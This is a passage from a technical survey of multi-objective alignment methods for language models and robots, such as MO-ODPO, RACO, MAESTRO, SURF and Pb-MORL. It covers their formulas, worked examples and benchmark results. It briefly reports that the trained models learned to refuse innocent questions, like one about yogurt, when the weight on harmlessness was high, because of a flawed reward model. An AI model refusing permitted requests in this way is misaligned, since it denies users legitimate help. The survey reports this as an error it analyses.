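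Rewards-in-Context, also from 2024, puts target scores in the prompt instead of weights. The model learns from responses labelled with their actual scores, so a prompt with targets of high helpfulness and moderate harmlessness should produce a response of that kind. Training is ordinary imitation of examples, which takes little compute. But the developer must know the range of each reward and have a rule for turning a user's weights into target scores.

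The 2025 results for Rewards-in-Context depend on the measure. In the Reddit comparison in *Bone Soups*, it had a larger hypervolume than Bone Soup, but its front had only six points and it gave poor control over where its responses landed. Gupta and colleagues found that it spread out along a front early in training and then stopped improving.

Multi-objective online DPO (MO-ODPO) puts the weights in the prompt. For each training prompt, it draws a weight vector from a Dirichlet distribution, rounds the weights to one decimal place and adds them as a prefix. The current model then generates two responses. Reward models, which are not given the prefix, score each response on every objective, and the response with the higher weighted score becomes the preferred response y⁺ in an ordinary DPO update.

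For example, suppose two responses score (0.9, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.9) on helpfulness and harmlessness. Weights of (0.8, 0.2) give totals of 0.76 and 0.50, so the first response is preferred. Weights of (0.2, 0.8) give totals of 0.34 and 0.80, so the second is preferred. Because the reward models determine these preferences, no person has to compare responses under a stated weight. MO-ODPO needs a reward model for each objective, but these can come from unrelated datasets.

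Gupta and colleagues tested MO-ODPO on Anthropic-HH and TL;DR, using two small versions of Google's PaLM 2 and eleven weight vectors. It Pareto-dominated Rewarded Soups, Rewards-in-Context and a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning that also had the weights in its prompt. It did not dominate merged experts trained with online DPO, which scored highest on individual objectives but had worse intermediate trade-offs.

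As a check on the reward models, Gemini 1.0 Ultra compared 1,000 responses under weights favouring each objective in turn. MO-ODPO's win rate was 3 to 15 per cent higher than the other methods'. Its smallest advantage was over the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, which suggests that putting weights in the prompt works well even without online DPO.

MO-ODPO also roughly matched five specialist models, each trained with online DPO for one weight vector, although together those used 2.5 times as much computation. Each result comes from a single run, however, and the gaps between methods shrank considerably when the researchers penalised long responses, so some of MO-ODPO's advantage came from its longer answers.

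The distribution of training weights also mattered. On Anthropic-HH, drawing mostly extreme weights produced a model that could be helpful or harmless but could not balance the two. On TL;DR, drawing mostly central weights kept the model near one point on the front. The best Dirichlet parameter was 1.0 for Anthropic-HH and 0.7 for TL;DR.

Lee and colleagues' 2026 comparison favours a newer conditioned model over Rewarded Soups, Rewards-in-Context and Panacea, but does not include MODPO or MO-ODPO.

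### Replacing weights with minimum standards

In one of Gupta and colleagues' examples, the MO-ODPO model's answer to a question about how to spike someone's drink depended on the user-controlled weights. With a weight of 0.8 on harmlessness, the model refused. With 0.8 on helpfulness, it listed ways to spike the drink and added that doing so was dangerous and potentially criminal. A weighted sum sets no minimum for harmlessness, so enough helpfulness can compensate for any harm.

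Agnihotri, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, propose setting such minimums directly. They argue that users seldom state weights, that weights such as "0.6 helpful, 0.4 safe" are hard to interpret, and that weighted sums miss parts of the Pareto front.

This last objection is weaker for language models, because they sample their responses. The KL penalty also gives each weight vector a single optimum that shifts smoothly as the weights change. With exact optimisation, weighted sums would reach every efficient trade-off between the penalised scores. Real training is inexact and may still miss some of them.

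Their method maximises one primary objective and sets a floor for each of the others:

maximise P₁(π) − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref), subject to P_k(π) ≥ b_k for every other objective k

P_k(π) is the probability that a response from π beats one from a fixed comparison policy on objective k, and τ is the strength of the KL penalty. For example, a developer could maximise helpfulness while requiring the model to win at least 60 per cent of comparisons on harmlessness. A finite dataset can make a policy look safer than it is, so the algorithm requires a pessimistic estimate of P_k to meet the minimum.

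The algorithm gives each floor a multiplier, λ_k, which rises when the policy falls below that floor. For fixed multipliers, the best policy maximises P₁ + λ₂P₂ + λ₃P₃ + …, with the same KL penalty. This is again a weighted sum, but of win probabilities instead of reward scores, and the algorithm finds weights that meet the floors the user specifies.

In practice, the floors can fall during training. Agnihotri and colleagues say that suitable values are unknown in advance, so the algorithm periodically resets each floor to a fraction of what an earlier policy achieved. With a fraction of 0.9, a win rate of 0.60 sets a floor of 0.54. If the policy drops to that level, the next floor is about 0.49. A developer who needs a fixed safety standard would have to set the floor independently of earlier policies' results.

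Their experiment fine-tuned phi-1.5, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, for three objectives. The table gives average normalised rewards on 2,000 prompts.

| Method | Helpful | Humorous | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained method | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| MODPO | 0.04 | −0.09 | 0.08 |

The constrained method outperforms MODPO on every objective, but Rewards-in-Context is slightly more harmless than the constrained method. The comparison is limited because it gives only one row per method, while each method can produce a whole front. The constrained method also needs a judgement on every objective for every pair of responses, whereas MO-ODPO can use separate datasets. Changing the floor requires another training run.

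### Rewarding balance

Xiong and Singh change the way the scores combine. They use

R = ( α₁r₁^p + α₂r₂^p + … )^(1/p), with p ≤ 1

where the α values are the user's weights. Setting p = 1 gives the ordinary weighted sum. Lower values penalise imbalance more, and as p falls towards minus infinity only the worst objective counts.

This can change which of the robot's five policies is best. With p = 0.5 and a weight of 0.8 on speed, E scores highest at 6.64, ahead of A at 6.4 and C at 6, even though no weighted sum could select E.

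Optimising this formula directly would mean retraining whenever α or p changed. Xiong and Singh instead solve a series of weighted sums. They set a target level for R, measure the current policy's average score on each objective, and find the nearest set of scores that meets the target. The direction from the current scores to these target scores gives the new weights, so an objective further below its target score gets more weight. Multi-Objective Decoding then combines the experts, using the average of the directions so far as the weights. After seven rounds, the result is still a weighted combination of the original experts.

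They tested this on Llama 2 7B with p = 0.5, measuring how far each method's scores fell from the target. With equal weights on harmlessness and helpfulness, the procedure's distance was 0.015, against 0.078 for Rewarded Soups and 0.103 for ordinary Multi-Objective Decoding. For harmlessness and humour, it was 0.720, barely below the 0.723 for ordinary Multi-Objective Decoding. Since the other two methods were not designed to reach this target, these results show that the procedure can optimise for a non-linear goal, but not that people prefer its responses.

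Once the experts are trained, the method needs no further training, but each new goal requires several rounds of generating and scoring responses, and every expert must run for each token. The developer also has to choose p and the target level. The formula needs non-negative scores with a meaningful zero, which comparisons cannot provide, so in their theory Xiong and Singh fix the level by assuming that a known baseline policy has a known average score.

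### Adjusting the balance during training

When two objectives conflict, an update that improves their weighted sum can make one of them worse, even if another update would improve both. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by correcting each training step. Its method, RACO, computes a separate DPO loss and gradient, gᵢ, for each objective. It then starts from the weighted gradient g₀ = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ and searches nearby for the direction that maximises the smaller of the two objectives' improvements.

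The search produces correction weights, p₁ and p₂, which change at every step. RACO caps each at the user's weight for that objective to stop the correction from favouring an objective the user cares little about. With w = (0.8, 0.2), for example, correction weights of (0.3, 0.7) become (0.3, 0.2). RACO then adds a step of limited length in the direction of 0.3g₁ + 0.2g₂.

Chen and colleagues prove that, under standard smoothness assumptions, any point this procedure converges to is a stationary point of the original weighted loss, where the gradient of that loss is zero. The correction changes the training path, and possibly which stationary point training reaches, but the weighted loss remains the objective.

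RACO was tested on summaries where quality conflicted with brevity. In 60 per cent of the 92,858 training pairs, the better summary was the longer one. With unequal weights, simply weighting the DPO losses generally improved the favoured objective at the other's expense, while RACO improved both on Qwen3-4B. RACO also had the best Pareto front on Llama 3.1 8B.

On BeaverTails, GPT-5.1 compared RACO's responses with those of two other methods, giving priority to harmlessness. For the instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B, RACO won between 51 and 79 per cent of comparisons, depending on the weights and the other method. For some other models, its win rate was below half, and as low as 43 per cent. The experiments did not include MODPO itself.

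RACO needs no reward models, but it must compute a gradient for every objective at every step. The best limit on the correction varied between models, from 0.4 to 0.8 of the length of g₀. The user's weights stay fixed throughout a run, so each new trade-off requires another model. Lee and colleagues instead train a single conditioned model and change the distribution of weights it receives.

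## MAESTRO: choosing which weights to train on

A developer who trains one language model for many weights has to decide which weights to put in the training prompts. Most methods, including Panacea and MO-ODPO, fix a distribution in advance. *COS-DPO* (2024), another weight-conditioned method, also does this, using a Dirichlet distribution. Gupta and colleagues found that the best Dirichlet parameter differed between datasets. MAESTRO, released by Lee and colleagues in October 2026, adjusts the distribution during training, moving it towards the weights where the model currently scores worst.

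### Three fixed distributions

With two objectives, the Dirichlet distribution has two parameters, a₁ and a₂. The probability density at the weights (w, 1 − w) is proportional to w^(a₁ − 1) · (1 − w)^(a₂ − 1). With parameters (1, 1), every w is equally likely, so 40 per cent of draws give one objective more than 0.8 of the weight. With (5, 5), draws cluster around equal weights, and 4 per cent give one objective more than 0.8. With (0.5, 0.5), w clusters near 0 and 1, and 59 per cent do.

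Lee and colleagues trained the same model under each of these distributions on the dialogue dataset HH-RLHF (Gupta and colleagues call it Anthropic-HH). Of the three, (5, 5) gave the best front for harmlessness against helpfulness but the worst for humour against helpfulness, where the front collapsed to a narrow range of outcomes. Sampling near the edges with (0.5, 0.5) recovered it. A developer cannot know before training which setting a new pair of objectives needs, and the best setting may change as the model improves.

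### From the average to the worst case

Let J_w(θ) be the average weighted score of a model with parameters θ when its prompts contain the weights w. Training under a fixed distribution p maximises the average of these scores:

max over θ of E[ J_w(θ) ], with w drawn from p

An average can hide poor performance on rare weights. Suppose 10 per cent of sampled weights come from a difficult region. Model X scores 3 in that region and 7 elsewhere, while model Y scores 4 in that region and 6 elsewhere. X averages 6.6 and Y averages 5.8, so training on the average favours X, even though Y does better in the difficult region.

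MAESTRO maximises the score under the least favourable Dirichlet distribution:

max over θ of min over a of E[ J_w(θ) ], with w drawn from Dirichlet(a)

The two goals conflict only because a single model has limited capacity and training time. A model that was optimal for every weight vector would satisfy both. Lee and colleagues prove that a model within ε of the best attainable score at every weight vector is also within ε of the best worst-case score. However, a model can have the best possible worst-case score and still perform poorly at other weights.

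If the minimum were taken over single weight vectors instead, training would concentrate on one vector and jump whenever a different one became the worst. A Dirichlet distribution with bounded parameters spreads the draws over a neighbourhood, but with two objectives it can have only one peak between the extremes. If a model were weak at w = 0.3 and w = 0.7 but strong at 0.5, no Dirichlet distribution could peak at both weak points.

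### One training iteration

Each iteration starts with eight prompts. For each one, the algorithm draws weights from the current Dirichlet distribution and writes them into the prompt, for example as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", along with a short description of each objective. The model responds, and the reward models score each response on every objective.

These scores can be on very different scales, so the algorithm replaces each with a relative score. For response j and objective i, this is

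r̃ᵢⱼ = the average of σ( rᵢⱼ − rᵢₖ ) over the other responses k in the batch

The relative score is close to 1 if the response clearly beats the rest of the batch and close to 0 if it clearly loses. Rⱼ is the weighted sum of a response's relative scores.

Next, the adversary, which is the part of the algorithm that chooses the weights, updates each Dirichlet parameter:

gᵢ = the average over j of ( Rⱼ − R̄ ) · ( log wᵢⱼ − E[log wᵢ] )

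new aᵢ = aᵢ · exp( −η gᵢ )

R̄ is the batch average, E[log wᵢ] is the mean of log wᵢ under the current distribution, and η is a step size, set to 0.1 for two objectives. If responses written under a high weight on objective i tend to score below average, gᵢ is negative and aᵢ rises, so later prompts get more weight on that objective. The algorithm keeps every parameter between 0.001 and 100.

Finally, the algorithm draws weights for 64 more prompts from the updated distribution and trains the model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO raises the probability of responses that scored better than expected and limits the size of each change. Training uses the original rewards and a KL penalty, while the relative scores affect only the choice of weights.

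Here is an adversary update with three responses instead of eight, starting from parameters (1, 1). Each pair lists harmlessness and then helpfulness.

| Weights | Rewards | Relative scores | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | (2, 0) | (0.73, 0.38) | 0.70 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 1) | (0.38, 0.73) | 0.56 |
| (0.1, 0.9) | (1, 0) | (0.38, 0.38) | 0.38 |

The third prompt asked mainly for helpfulness and got an unhelpful response. The average R is 0.55, and the mean of log w under parameters (1, 1) is −1, so for harmlessness

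g₁ = [ 0.150 × (log 0.9 + 1) + 0.012 × (log 0.5 + 1) − 0.162 × (log 0.1 + 1) ] / 3 = 0.116

The same calculation gives −0.112 for helpfulness. The parameters become (0.988, 1.011), which raises the average weight on helpfulness from 0.500 to 0.506. These steps can accumulate because one pass through BeaverTails takes several hundred iterations.

The signal is noisy, because a response can also score badly when its prompt is difficult. Drawing the weights at random averages out this noise over many iterations. Lee and colleagues call the update a heuristic, because the relative scores don't give an unbiased gradient of the worst-case objective.

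### Results and training cost

Lee and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B with each method and tested eleven weight vectors for each pair of objectives. Reward models supplied all the scores. The table gives averages over five runs for two of the pairs: harmlessness and helpfulness on BeaverTails, and the quality and faithfulness of Reddit summaries. "Mean" and "lowest" are the mean and lowest weighted scores across the eleven weight vectors.

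| Method | BeaverTails: hypervolume | Mean | Lowest | Summaries: hypervolume | Mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | 10.6 | 1.32 | 0.76 | 1.48 | 0.60 | −0.28 |
| Bone Soup | 9.5 | 1.12 | 0.41 | 1.47 | 0.65 | −0.18 |
| Rewarded Soups | 8.8 | 0.98 | 0.29 | 0.92 | 0.33 | −0.27 |
| Panacea | 7.7 | 0.77 | 0.32 | 0.79 | 0.67 | −0.62 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 6.6 | 0.83 | 0.02 | 1.32 | 0.33 | −0.24 |

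MAESTRO led on every BeaverTails measure, and its lead was larger for humour and helpfulness, where its hypervolume was 8.9 and Bone Soup's was 7.0. Humour and helpfulness may conflict partly because the humour reward model scores brief, casual replies higher than long explanations. On HH-RLHF, MAESTRO was ahead for harmlessness and helpfulness but about level with Bone Soup for humour and helpfulness.

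MAESTRO's fronts also matched or exceeded those of the separate models trained with multi-objective RLHF. A shared model could not beat an ideally trained separate model at the scalarisation weights the separate model was trained on, so where MAESTRO was ahead, the separate models were probably not fully optimised.

MAESTRO took 8.95 GPU hours to train on BeaverTails. Rewarded Soups took 18.5, Bone Soup at least 18.8, Rewards-in-Context 20.1 and Panacea 20.4. The eleven runs of multi-objective RLHF took 101.9 in total, so MAESTRO used about as much GPU time as one of those runs.

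On summaries, MAESTRO had the highest hypervolume, but its lead was much smaller than the variation between runs. It came third on the mean score and fourth on the lowest score. *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features* (2022) warns that a varied set of poor policies can have a high hypervolume and a low mean, so the mean matters here.

Lee and colleagues attribute the weak result to a lack of conflict between the two objectives. They generated responses from a model trained for neither objective and checked how often the two reward models ranked a pair in the same order. For harmlessness and helpfulness, the reward models ranked only 26 per cent of pairs in the same order, so improving one score usually lowers the other. For summaries, the figure was 44 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance. With a different reward model for summary quality, MAESTRO gave nearly identical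 responses at all weights, and even separately trained models differed only slightly in their scores. A lack of conflict explains a short front, but it doesn't explain why Panacea and Bone Soup had higher mean scores on the same task.

In the comparisons, the researchers ran Bone Soup without its extrapolation step because the published code tunes that step on data that overlaps with the training set. They also left MO-ODPO, the most similar method, out of the main results because their reimplementation produced collapsed fronts even after four passes through the data. They attribute this to their training set-up rather than the method.

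### What the adversary contributes

Comparing MAESTRO with the three fixed distributions is the clearest test of the adversary, because everything else stays the same. On HH-RLHF, MAESTRO covered about the same range as the (5, 5) distribution for harmlessness and helpfulness, with a somewhat better trade-off at each point. For humour and helpfulness, it improved on all three distributions by a wider margin. A developer who used the best of the three instead of MAESTRO would therefore have lost little on harmlessness and helpfulness, but more on humour and helpfulness.

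Other details mattered less. Replacing the relative scores with rewards rescaled to a common range barely changed the fronts, though relative scores are convenient because the developer doesn't need to know each reward's range. Removing the objectives' descriptions from the prompt reduced coverage at extreme weights.

When Lee and colleagues rescored the responses for harmlessness and helpfulness with reward models not used in training, MAESTRO stayed ahead, while Rewards-in-Context fell far behind. The test also showed that the original harmlessness reward model for HH-RLHF wrongly rewarded refusals of innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt, while the new one penalised them. All the methods had learned to refuse such questions when the weight on harmlessness was high, and choosing better weights cannot correct this error in the rewards.

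### Difficult weights and under-trained weights

MAESTRO trains more at weights where the policy's weighted score is low, but the score may be low because nothing better is possible at those weights. The delivery robot can score 10 when only speed or only safety counts, but at most 6 when they count equally, so even a perfectly trained policy scores lowest in the middle of the weight range.

This pattern is general because each policy's weighted score is a straight line when plotted against w. The best attainable score at each w is the highest of these lines, so it traces a convex curve. The curve never rises above the straight line joining its two ends, and it usually dips between them when objectives conflict.

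Suppose a partly trained policy follows C at w = 0.5 and E at w = 0.9. It scores 6 at w = 0.5, which is the best possible score there, and 7.8 at w = 0.9, where A would score 9. A rule that selects weights with low scores would train the policy more at w = 0.5, where it can't improve.

MAESTRO's relative scores do not solve this problem, because they compare a response with the rest of the batch rather than with the best possible response for its weights. If the rewards in the earlier example were (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2), and no better responses existed, the update would still raise both Dirichlet parameters to 1.003, so future draws would move slightly towards the centre.

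Lee and colleagues observe that weighted scores are much higher at extreme weights than near the centre. They welcome the resulting focus on central weights, because the objectives conflict there. This reasoning fits harmlessness and helpfulness, where central sampling works well, but it fits humour and helpfulness poorly, because central sampling collapsed that front while MAESTRO did well. None of their figures shows how the Dirichlet parameters changed during training, so it is unclear why MAESTRO succeeded on that pair.

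A related weakness of the pure worst-case goal is that a policy can ignore the weights and still rank equal to one that switches correctly between A, B and C. A robot that always follows C scores 6 whatever the weights, and no policy can have a higher minimum. MAESTRO is partly protected from this because it samples a range of weights and PPO improves the model at all of them.

Regret, the gap between the best attainable score and the actual one, would distinguish the two cases. In the robot example, regret is 0 at w = 0.5 and 1.2 at w = 0.9. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) proves a similar advantage for agents that train in many environments. If success and failure are clearly separated and some policy succeeds wherever success is possible, minimising the largest regret produces such a policy. Maximising the lowest score may not produce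 one, because a single impossible environment can give every policy the same lowest score. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) applies worst-case regret to language models, but with uncertain rewards rather than uncertain weights.

To use regret, MAESTRO would need the best attainable score for each weight vector. Estimating these scores directly would take a separate training run for each vector.

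### Optimistic Linear Support

An older algorithm, Optimistic Linear Support, trains one policy at a time. After each run, it finds the corner weights, where two of the known policies tie for the best score, and chooses among them by how much improvement is still possible. *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mossalam, Assael and colleagues, 2016) combined this algorithm with deep Q-learning.

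For the robot, it first trains with all the weight on one objective and then with all the weight on the other, and finds B and A. Both score 5 at w = 0.5. The first two runs show that no policy scores above 10 on either objective, but they do not rule out an undiscovered policy at (10, 10). That policy would score 10 at w = 0.5, so the possible improvement there is 5.

Training there finds C, with a score of 6, and creates new corners at 0.4 and 0.6. No policy can score above 6 at equal weights, so the highest score still possible at w = 0.6 is 6.8, from a policy at (10, 2). That would be an improvement of 0.8, and the same improvement is possible at 0.4. Training at both corners finds nothing better, and the search ends after five runs with the full convex coverage set. Scores at w = 0.5 are still as low as anywhere, but the algorithm doesn't train there again because no improvement is possible.

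*Demonstration Guided Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites a theorem by Roijers showing that the largest possible improvement always lies at a corner, so only the corners need to be checked. A task with finitely many states and actions has only finitely many corners. *Sample-Efficient Multi-Objective Learning via Generalized Policy Improvement Prioritization* (2023) uses this fact to prove that a related method must finish.

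These guarantees assume that each run finds the best policy for its weights, or comes very close. Training a neural network cannot guarantee this, so Mossalam and colleagues treat the possible improvement as a heuristic. They also save work by starting each run from the network trained at the nearest earlier weights, with its last layer reset, but they still have to train a new policy for each weight vector they try. Researchers have since used the deep-learning version in other work, for example in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025).

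### SURF: spacing the outcomes evenly

*SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) looks for weights whose outcomes are evenly spaced along the front, so that a user sees a representative range of trade-offs. Evenly spaced weights rarely achieve this, because the robot's best policy stays the same over a wide range of weights and then jumps to another.

A KL penalty removes the jumps but still leaves the outcomes unevenly spaced. Suppose the robot starts by choosing A, B and C equally often and then trains with a penalty of strength β = 1. Its average speed and safety change smoothly with w, but faster near the centre than near the ends. The table gives the straight-line distance between neighbouring outcomes for two sets of five weights.

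| Weights on speed | Distances between neighbouring outcomes |
|---|---|
| 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 1.3, 5.7, 5.7, 1.3 |
| 0, 0.37, 0.5, 0.63, 1 | 3.4, 3.6, 3.6, 3.4 |

SURF finds weights like those in the second row without knowing the front in advance. If s(w) is the distance travelled along the front as the weight rises from 0 to w, then Φ(w) = s(w)/s(1) is the fraction of the front covered so far. To divide the front into N equal parts, SURF picks the weights where Φ equals 0, 1/N, 2/N and so on up to 1.

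MAESTRO starts with evenly spaced weights, trains a policy briefly at each, and estimates Φ from the distances between the policies' scores. It then moves the weights, continues training from the existing policies, and repeats the process. It blends each new estimate of Φ with the previous one because partly trained policies give unreliable distances.

On a version of Deep Sea Treasure with a KL penalty, the largest gap between neighbouring outcomes was 1.45 times the smallest with SURF, 17 times with evenly spaced weights and 27 times with Optimistic Linear Support. Optimistic Linear Support does not aim for even spacing. SURF also had the largest hypervolume. Rewarded Soups had a ratio of only 1.04, but its policies fell short of the front, so even spacing alone is not evidence of quality.

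Jiang and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5 0.5B to summarise Reddit posts, using the same two reward models as MAESTRO's summary experiment. With six weight vectors and equal training for each, SURF cut the standard deviation of the gaps from 65 to 30 per cent of their mean. Hypervolume rose from 3.76 to 4.03, a difference smaller than the variation between evaluation batches. They left out Optimistic Linear Support because of the amount of computation it requires.

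SURF's distances depend on the units of the scores, so rescaling the safety scores would change the weights it chooses. The algorithm also handles only two objectives so far, and it trains a separate policy for each weight vector, whereas MAESTRO trains one model for all of them.

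## Pb-MORL and LEMUR: comparisons made under a stated weight

MAESTRO and SURF choose weights for objectives that already have scores, but often nobody has defined a score for every objective. An engineer may want a car to be fast, safe and comfortable without having a formula for comfort. Preference-based multi-objective reinforcement learning (Pb-MORL), which Mu and colleagues introduced in 2025, learns the scores from comparisons of behaviour. So does LEMUR, which Adikari and colleagues released in July 2026. In both methods, each comparison comes with a weight vector, and the teacher judges which behaviour is better under those weights.

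### A comparison with weights attached

In Pb-MORL, the teacher compares two segments, which are short stretches of behaviour with the same number of steps, H. Each answer becomes a record:

(segment 0, segment 1, w, p)

Here p is 0 if segment 0 is better under the weights w, 1 if segment 1 is better, and 0.5 if the teacher can't choose. (The paper's formula for its scripted teacher reverses 0 and 1.) The same pair of segments can appear in several records with different weights and different answers.

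The reward model r̂ takes a state and an action and produces one number for each objective. Let R̂₀ and R̂₁ be the discounted totals of these vectors over the two segments. The Bradley–Terry model then becomes

P(segment 1 preferred | w) = σ( w · R̂₁ − w · R̂₀ )

and the loss for one record is

L = −[ p log P(segment 1 preferred | w) + (1 − p) log P(segment 0 preferred | w) ]

The weights only combine the reward model's outputs and are not an input to it, so a single set of outputs has to fit the answers given under every weight vector.

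### Why one weight vector is not enough

Suppose the delivery robot's teacher always weights speed and safety equally, and compares a trip that scores (10, 0) on them, like policy A, with one that scores (6, 6), like policy C. Their weighted scores are 5 and 6, so the teacher prefers C. A reward model that scores the trips (5, 5) and (6, 6) fits this answer as well as the true scores do. But it ranks C first at every weight, whereas A ranks first under the true scores when the weight on speed is 0.7.

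More data at the same weights cannot correct the error. For any function f of the state and action, the two reward models

(r₁, r₂) and (r₁ + f/w₁, r₂ − f/w₂)

have the same weighted sum at w, so they make identical predictions for every question asked under w.

A second weight vector separates the speed score from the safety score. If the first trip scores a on speed and b on safety, a total of 5 at equal weights means 0.5a + 0.5b = 5, and a total of 7 at a speed weight of 0.7 means 0.7a + 0.3b = 7. Only a = 10 and b = 0 satisfy both equations. Separating the scores for d objectives takes d linearly independent weight vectors.

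Real comparisons provide less information than this, because a teacher reports only which trip is better, not its score. Comparing the same trips under several weights can still show how large the difference in one objective is relative to the difference in the other. The teacher prefers C when the weight on speed is below 0.6 and A when it is above. At 0.6, A's extra speed makes up for its lower safety, so 0.6 × (speed gain) = 0.4 × (safety loss), and the safety loss is 1.5 times the speed gain.

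Comparing the same two trips at different weights adds no information when one trip is both faster and safer, because the answer is the same at every weight. These comparisons also don't fix the overall scale of the rewards if the teacher never makes a mistake, because multiplying all the learned rewards by ten leaves every answer unchanged.

### The training loop and its workload

Pb-MORL learns the rewards and the policy together. The agent acts in its environment under varying weights and stores each step in a replay buffer, along with the reward vector that the current reward model predicts. Every 500 iterations, the algorithm draws 300 pairs of segments from the buffer and 10 weight vectors, asks the teacher about every pair under every weight vector, and updates the reward model with the 3,000 answers. Envelope Q-learning then trains the policy on the learned rewards.

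After each update of the reward model, the algorithm relabels the buffer, replacing every stored reward with the new model's prediction. An early model might have scored a near-collision as harmless, and without relabelling that error would stay in the training data. Relabelling needs no new answers, and *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to evaluate robot policies, lists relabelling among the techniques that let PEBBLE, a single-objective method from 2021, need fewer human labels.

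The workload would still be far too heavy for a person. In LEMUR's human trial, each teacher gave 200 answers in just under 30 minutes. At that pace, one Pb-MORL round would take about seven and a half hours, or somewhat less if the person watched each pair once and then answered under all ten weight vectors. Training ran for up to a million steps, which amounts to 2,000 rounds and six million answers if each iteration is a single step. A person would need 150 hours to give even a hundredth of those answers.

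### What the theorems assume

Mu and colleagues prove four theorems that link comparisons to the Pareto front. They assume a perfect teacher who can compare any two segments of any length under any weights. The teacher's answers must be symmetric (if one segment is better, the other is worse), transitive, and consistent (the same two segments always receive the same answer). The answers must also reflect a true reward function with bounded values.

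The proofs also assume that the best policy for any weight vector remains the best for all sufficiently similar ones, which lets them replace the continuous range of weights with a finite grid. Taken literally, this assumption fails for the robot at a weight of 0.6, since A is best just above it and C just below. But the proofs only require a grid with a point inside each policy's range, and steps of 0.1 would be small enough for the robot.

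The first two theorems concern a simple procedure. For each weight vector in the grid, it keeps every policy that no other policy beats. If the segments are long enough, all the policies it keeps are on the Pareto front, and if the front is convex, they cover all of it. How long is long enough depends on γ, on the largest possible weighted reward r_max, and on δ, the smallest difference between the weighted totals of any two segments:

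H ≥ log_γ( δ(1 − γ) / 2r_max )

With γ = 0.99, as in the experiments, and δ = r_max = 1, the bound requires segments of 528 steps. The experiments used segments of 3 to 10 steps. The bound does not matter on the fruit tree, where six steps cover a whole episode, but most of the other experiments fall outside the guarantee.

The proofs also treat a comparison of two segments as a comparison of the policies that produced them. This is valid only if a policy's results do not depend on chance. Otherwise, as Shao and colleagues object, one trip from each policy cannot show which policy a person prefers.

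The third theorem is the most interesting for human teachers because it doesn't ask them to judge trade-offs. The teacher answers only under weights of (1, 0) and (0, 1), saying which behaviour is faster and, separately, which is safer. A policy that loses to some other policy on every objective is off the front. The remaining policies form the front, including any dents in it, so this procedure would keep policy E. But it is not a practical algorithm, because it compares every policy with every other, and a task with only 20 states and 4 actions has about a trillion deterministic policies. Pb-MORL itself trains on weighted sums, so it would still miss E.

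According to the fourth theorem, if the reward model agrees with the teacher on every comparison, the policy that maximises the learned reward is the one the teacher considers best. The theorem gives no estimate of how many answers are needed to reach that agreement, or of how much worse the policy would be if the model and teacher disagreed slightly.

### Beating the oracle

Mu and colleagues tested Pb-MORL on five simulated tasks with a scripted teacher. They compared it with an "oracle", which was envelope Q-learning trained on the true rewards, and ran each method with five random seeds.

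| Task | Objectives | Steps per segment | Pb-MORL against the oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Sea Treasure | treasure, time | 7 | similar expected utility |
| Fruit tree | six nutrients | 6 | equal expected utility, higher hypervolume |
| Resource Gathering | survival, gold, gems | 10 | near-optimal expected utility, weaker hypervolume |
| Energy storage | electricity cost, battery life | 10 | higher expected utility, equal hypervolume |
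| Highway driving | speed, lane position, collisions | 3 or 6 | higher on both |

In Resource Gathering, an agent collects gold and gems while avoiding enemies, and its returns are always 0, 1 or −1. The researchers suggest that with such sparse rewards the learned model was imprecise in rare situations, which limited the hypervolume.

The results for energy storage and highway driving are surprising, because the scripted teacher computes all its answers from the same true rewards that the oracle receives. The answers contain less information than those rewards, since they do not record how much better one segment is than the other. Pb-MORL can therefore outperform the oracle only if its learned reward is easier to optimise, or by chance.

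For energy storage, Mu and colleagues argue that randomness and complex dynamics make the true reward hard to optimise directly, and that comparisons are a more flexible guide. On the highway, the oracle's performance rose, fell sharply and recovered slowly. They suggest that it first learned to drive fast and aggressively, then had to explore again once the consequences of collisions became apparent. They think agents learn relative judgements from comparisons, such as that safe overtaking is better than aggressive overtaking.

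The scripted teacher, though, only adds up the true rewards over three or six steps and compares the weighted totals, so its preferences contain no separate information about safe overtaking. Another possible explanation is that the reward model spreads the collision penalty over time. The true penalty arrives only at impact, but a model trained on whole segments may learn to give low scores to the tailgating beforehand, which would give the agent an earlier warning. No experiment in the paper distinguishes between these explanations, but training the same algorithm on a smoothed version of the true rewards could.

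Five runs are also few for a baseline this unstable, and a better-tuned oracle might not have collapsed. The experiments do support the more modest claim that a policy trained on learned rewards can do about as well as one trained on the true rewards when the teacher makes no mistakes and answering takes no effort.

### LEMUR: a reward model for each teacher

Part of the motivation for Pb-MORL is that people disagree, but the algorithm has a single teacher, who adopts whatever weights the question states. LEMUR has several teachers, each with their own weights. Teacher j has a profile ωⱼ, a weight vector over the objectives, and values behaviour by the weighted sum ωⱼ · r.

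LEMUR trains a separate reward model for each teacher from that teacher's answers alone. As in Pb-MORL, the model has one output for each objective, and it could not separate the objectives if every question used the teacher's profile ωⱼ as its weights. The algorithm therefore draws a new weight vector for each question from a Dirichlet distribution with parameters 30ωⱼ, which has mean ωⱼ. For a profile of (0.6, 0.4), the parameters are (18, 12), and about two-thirds of the draws put between 0.51 and 0.69 on the first objective.

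Such a narrow range gives little information about weights far from the profile. LEMUR doesn't need that information because it uses each teacher's model only at that teacher's profile, where it combines the model's outputs into one score, ωⱼ · r̂ⱼ. The teachers' scores form a new reward vector, with one component per teacher instead of one per objective.

Next, LEMUR trains a population of six policies with soft actor-critic, a reinforcement learning algorithm that can handle continuous actions. Each policy has its own weights over the teachers, and LEMUR relabels their shared replay buffer whenever the reward models change. Each teacher can then choose one of the policies.

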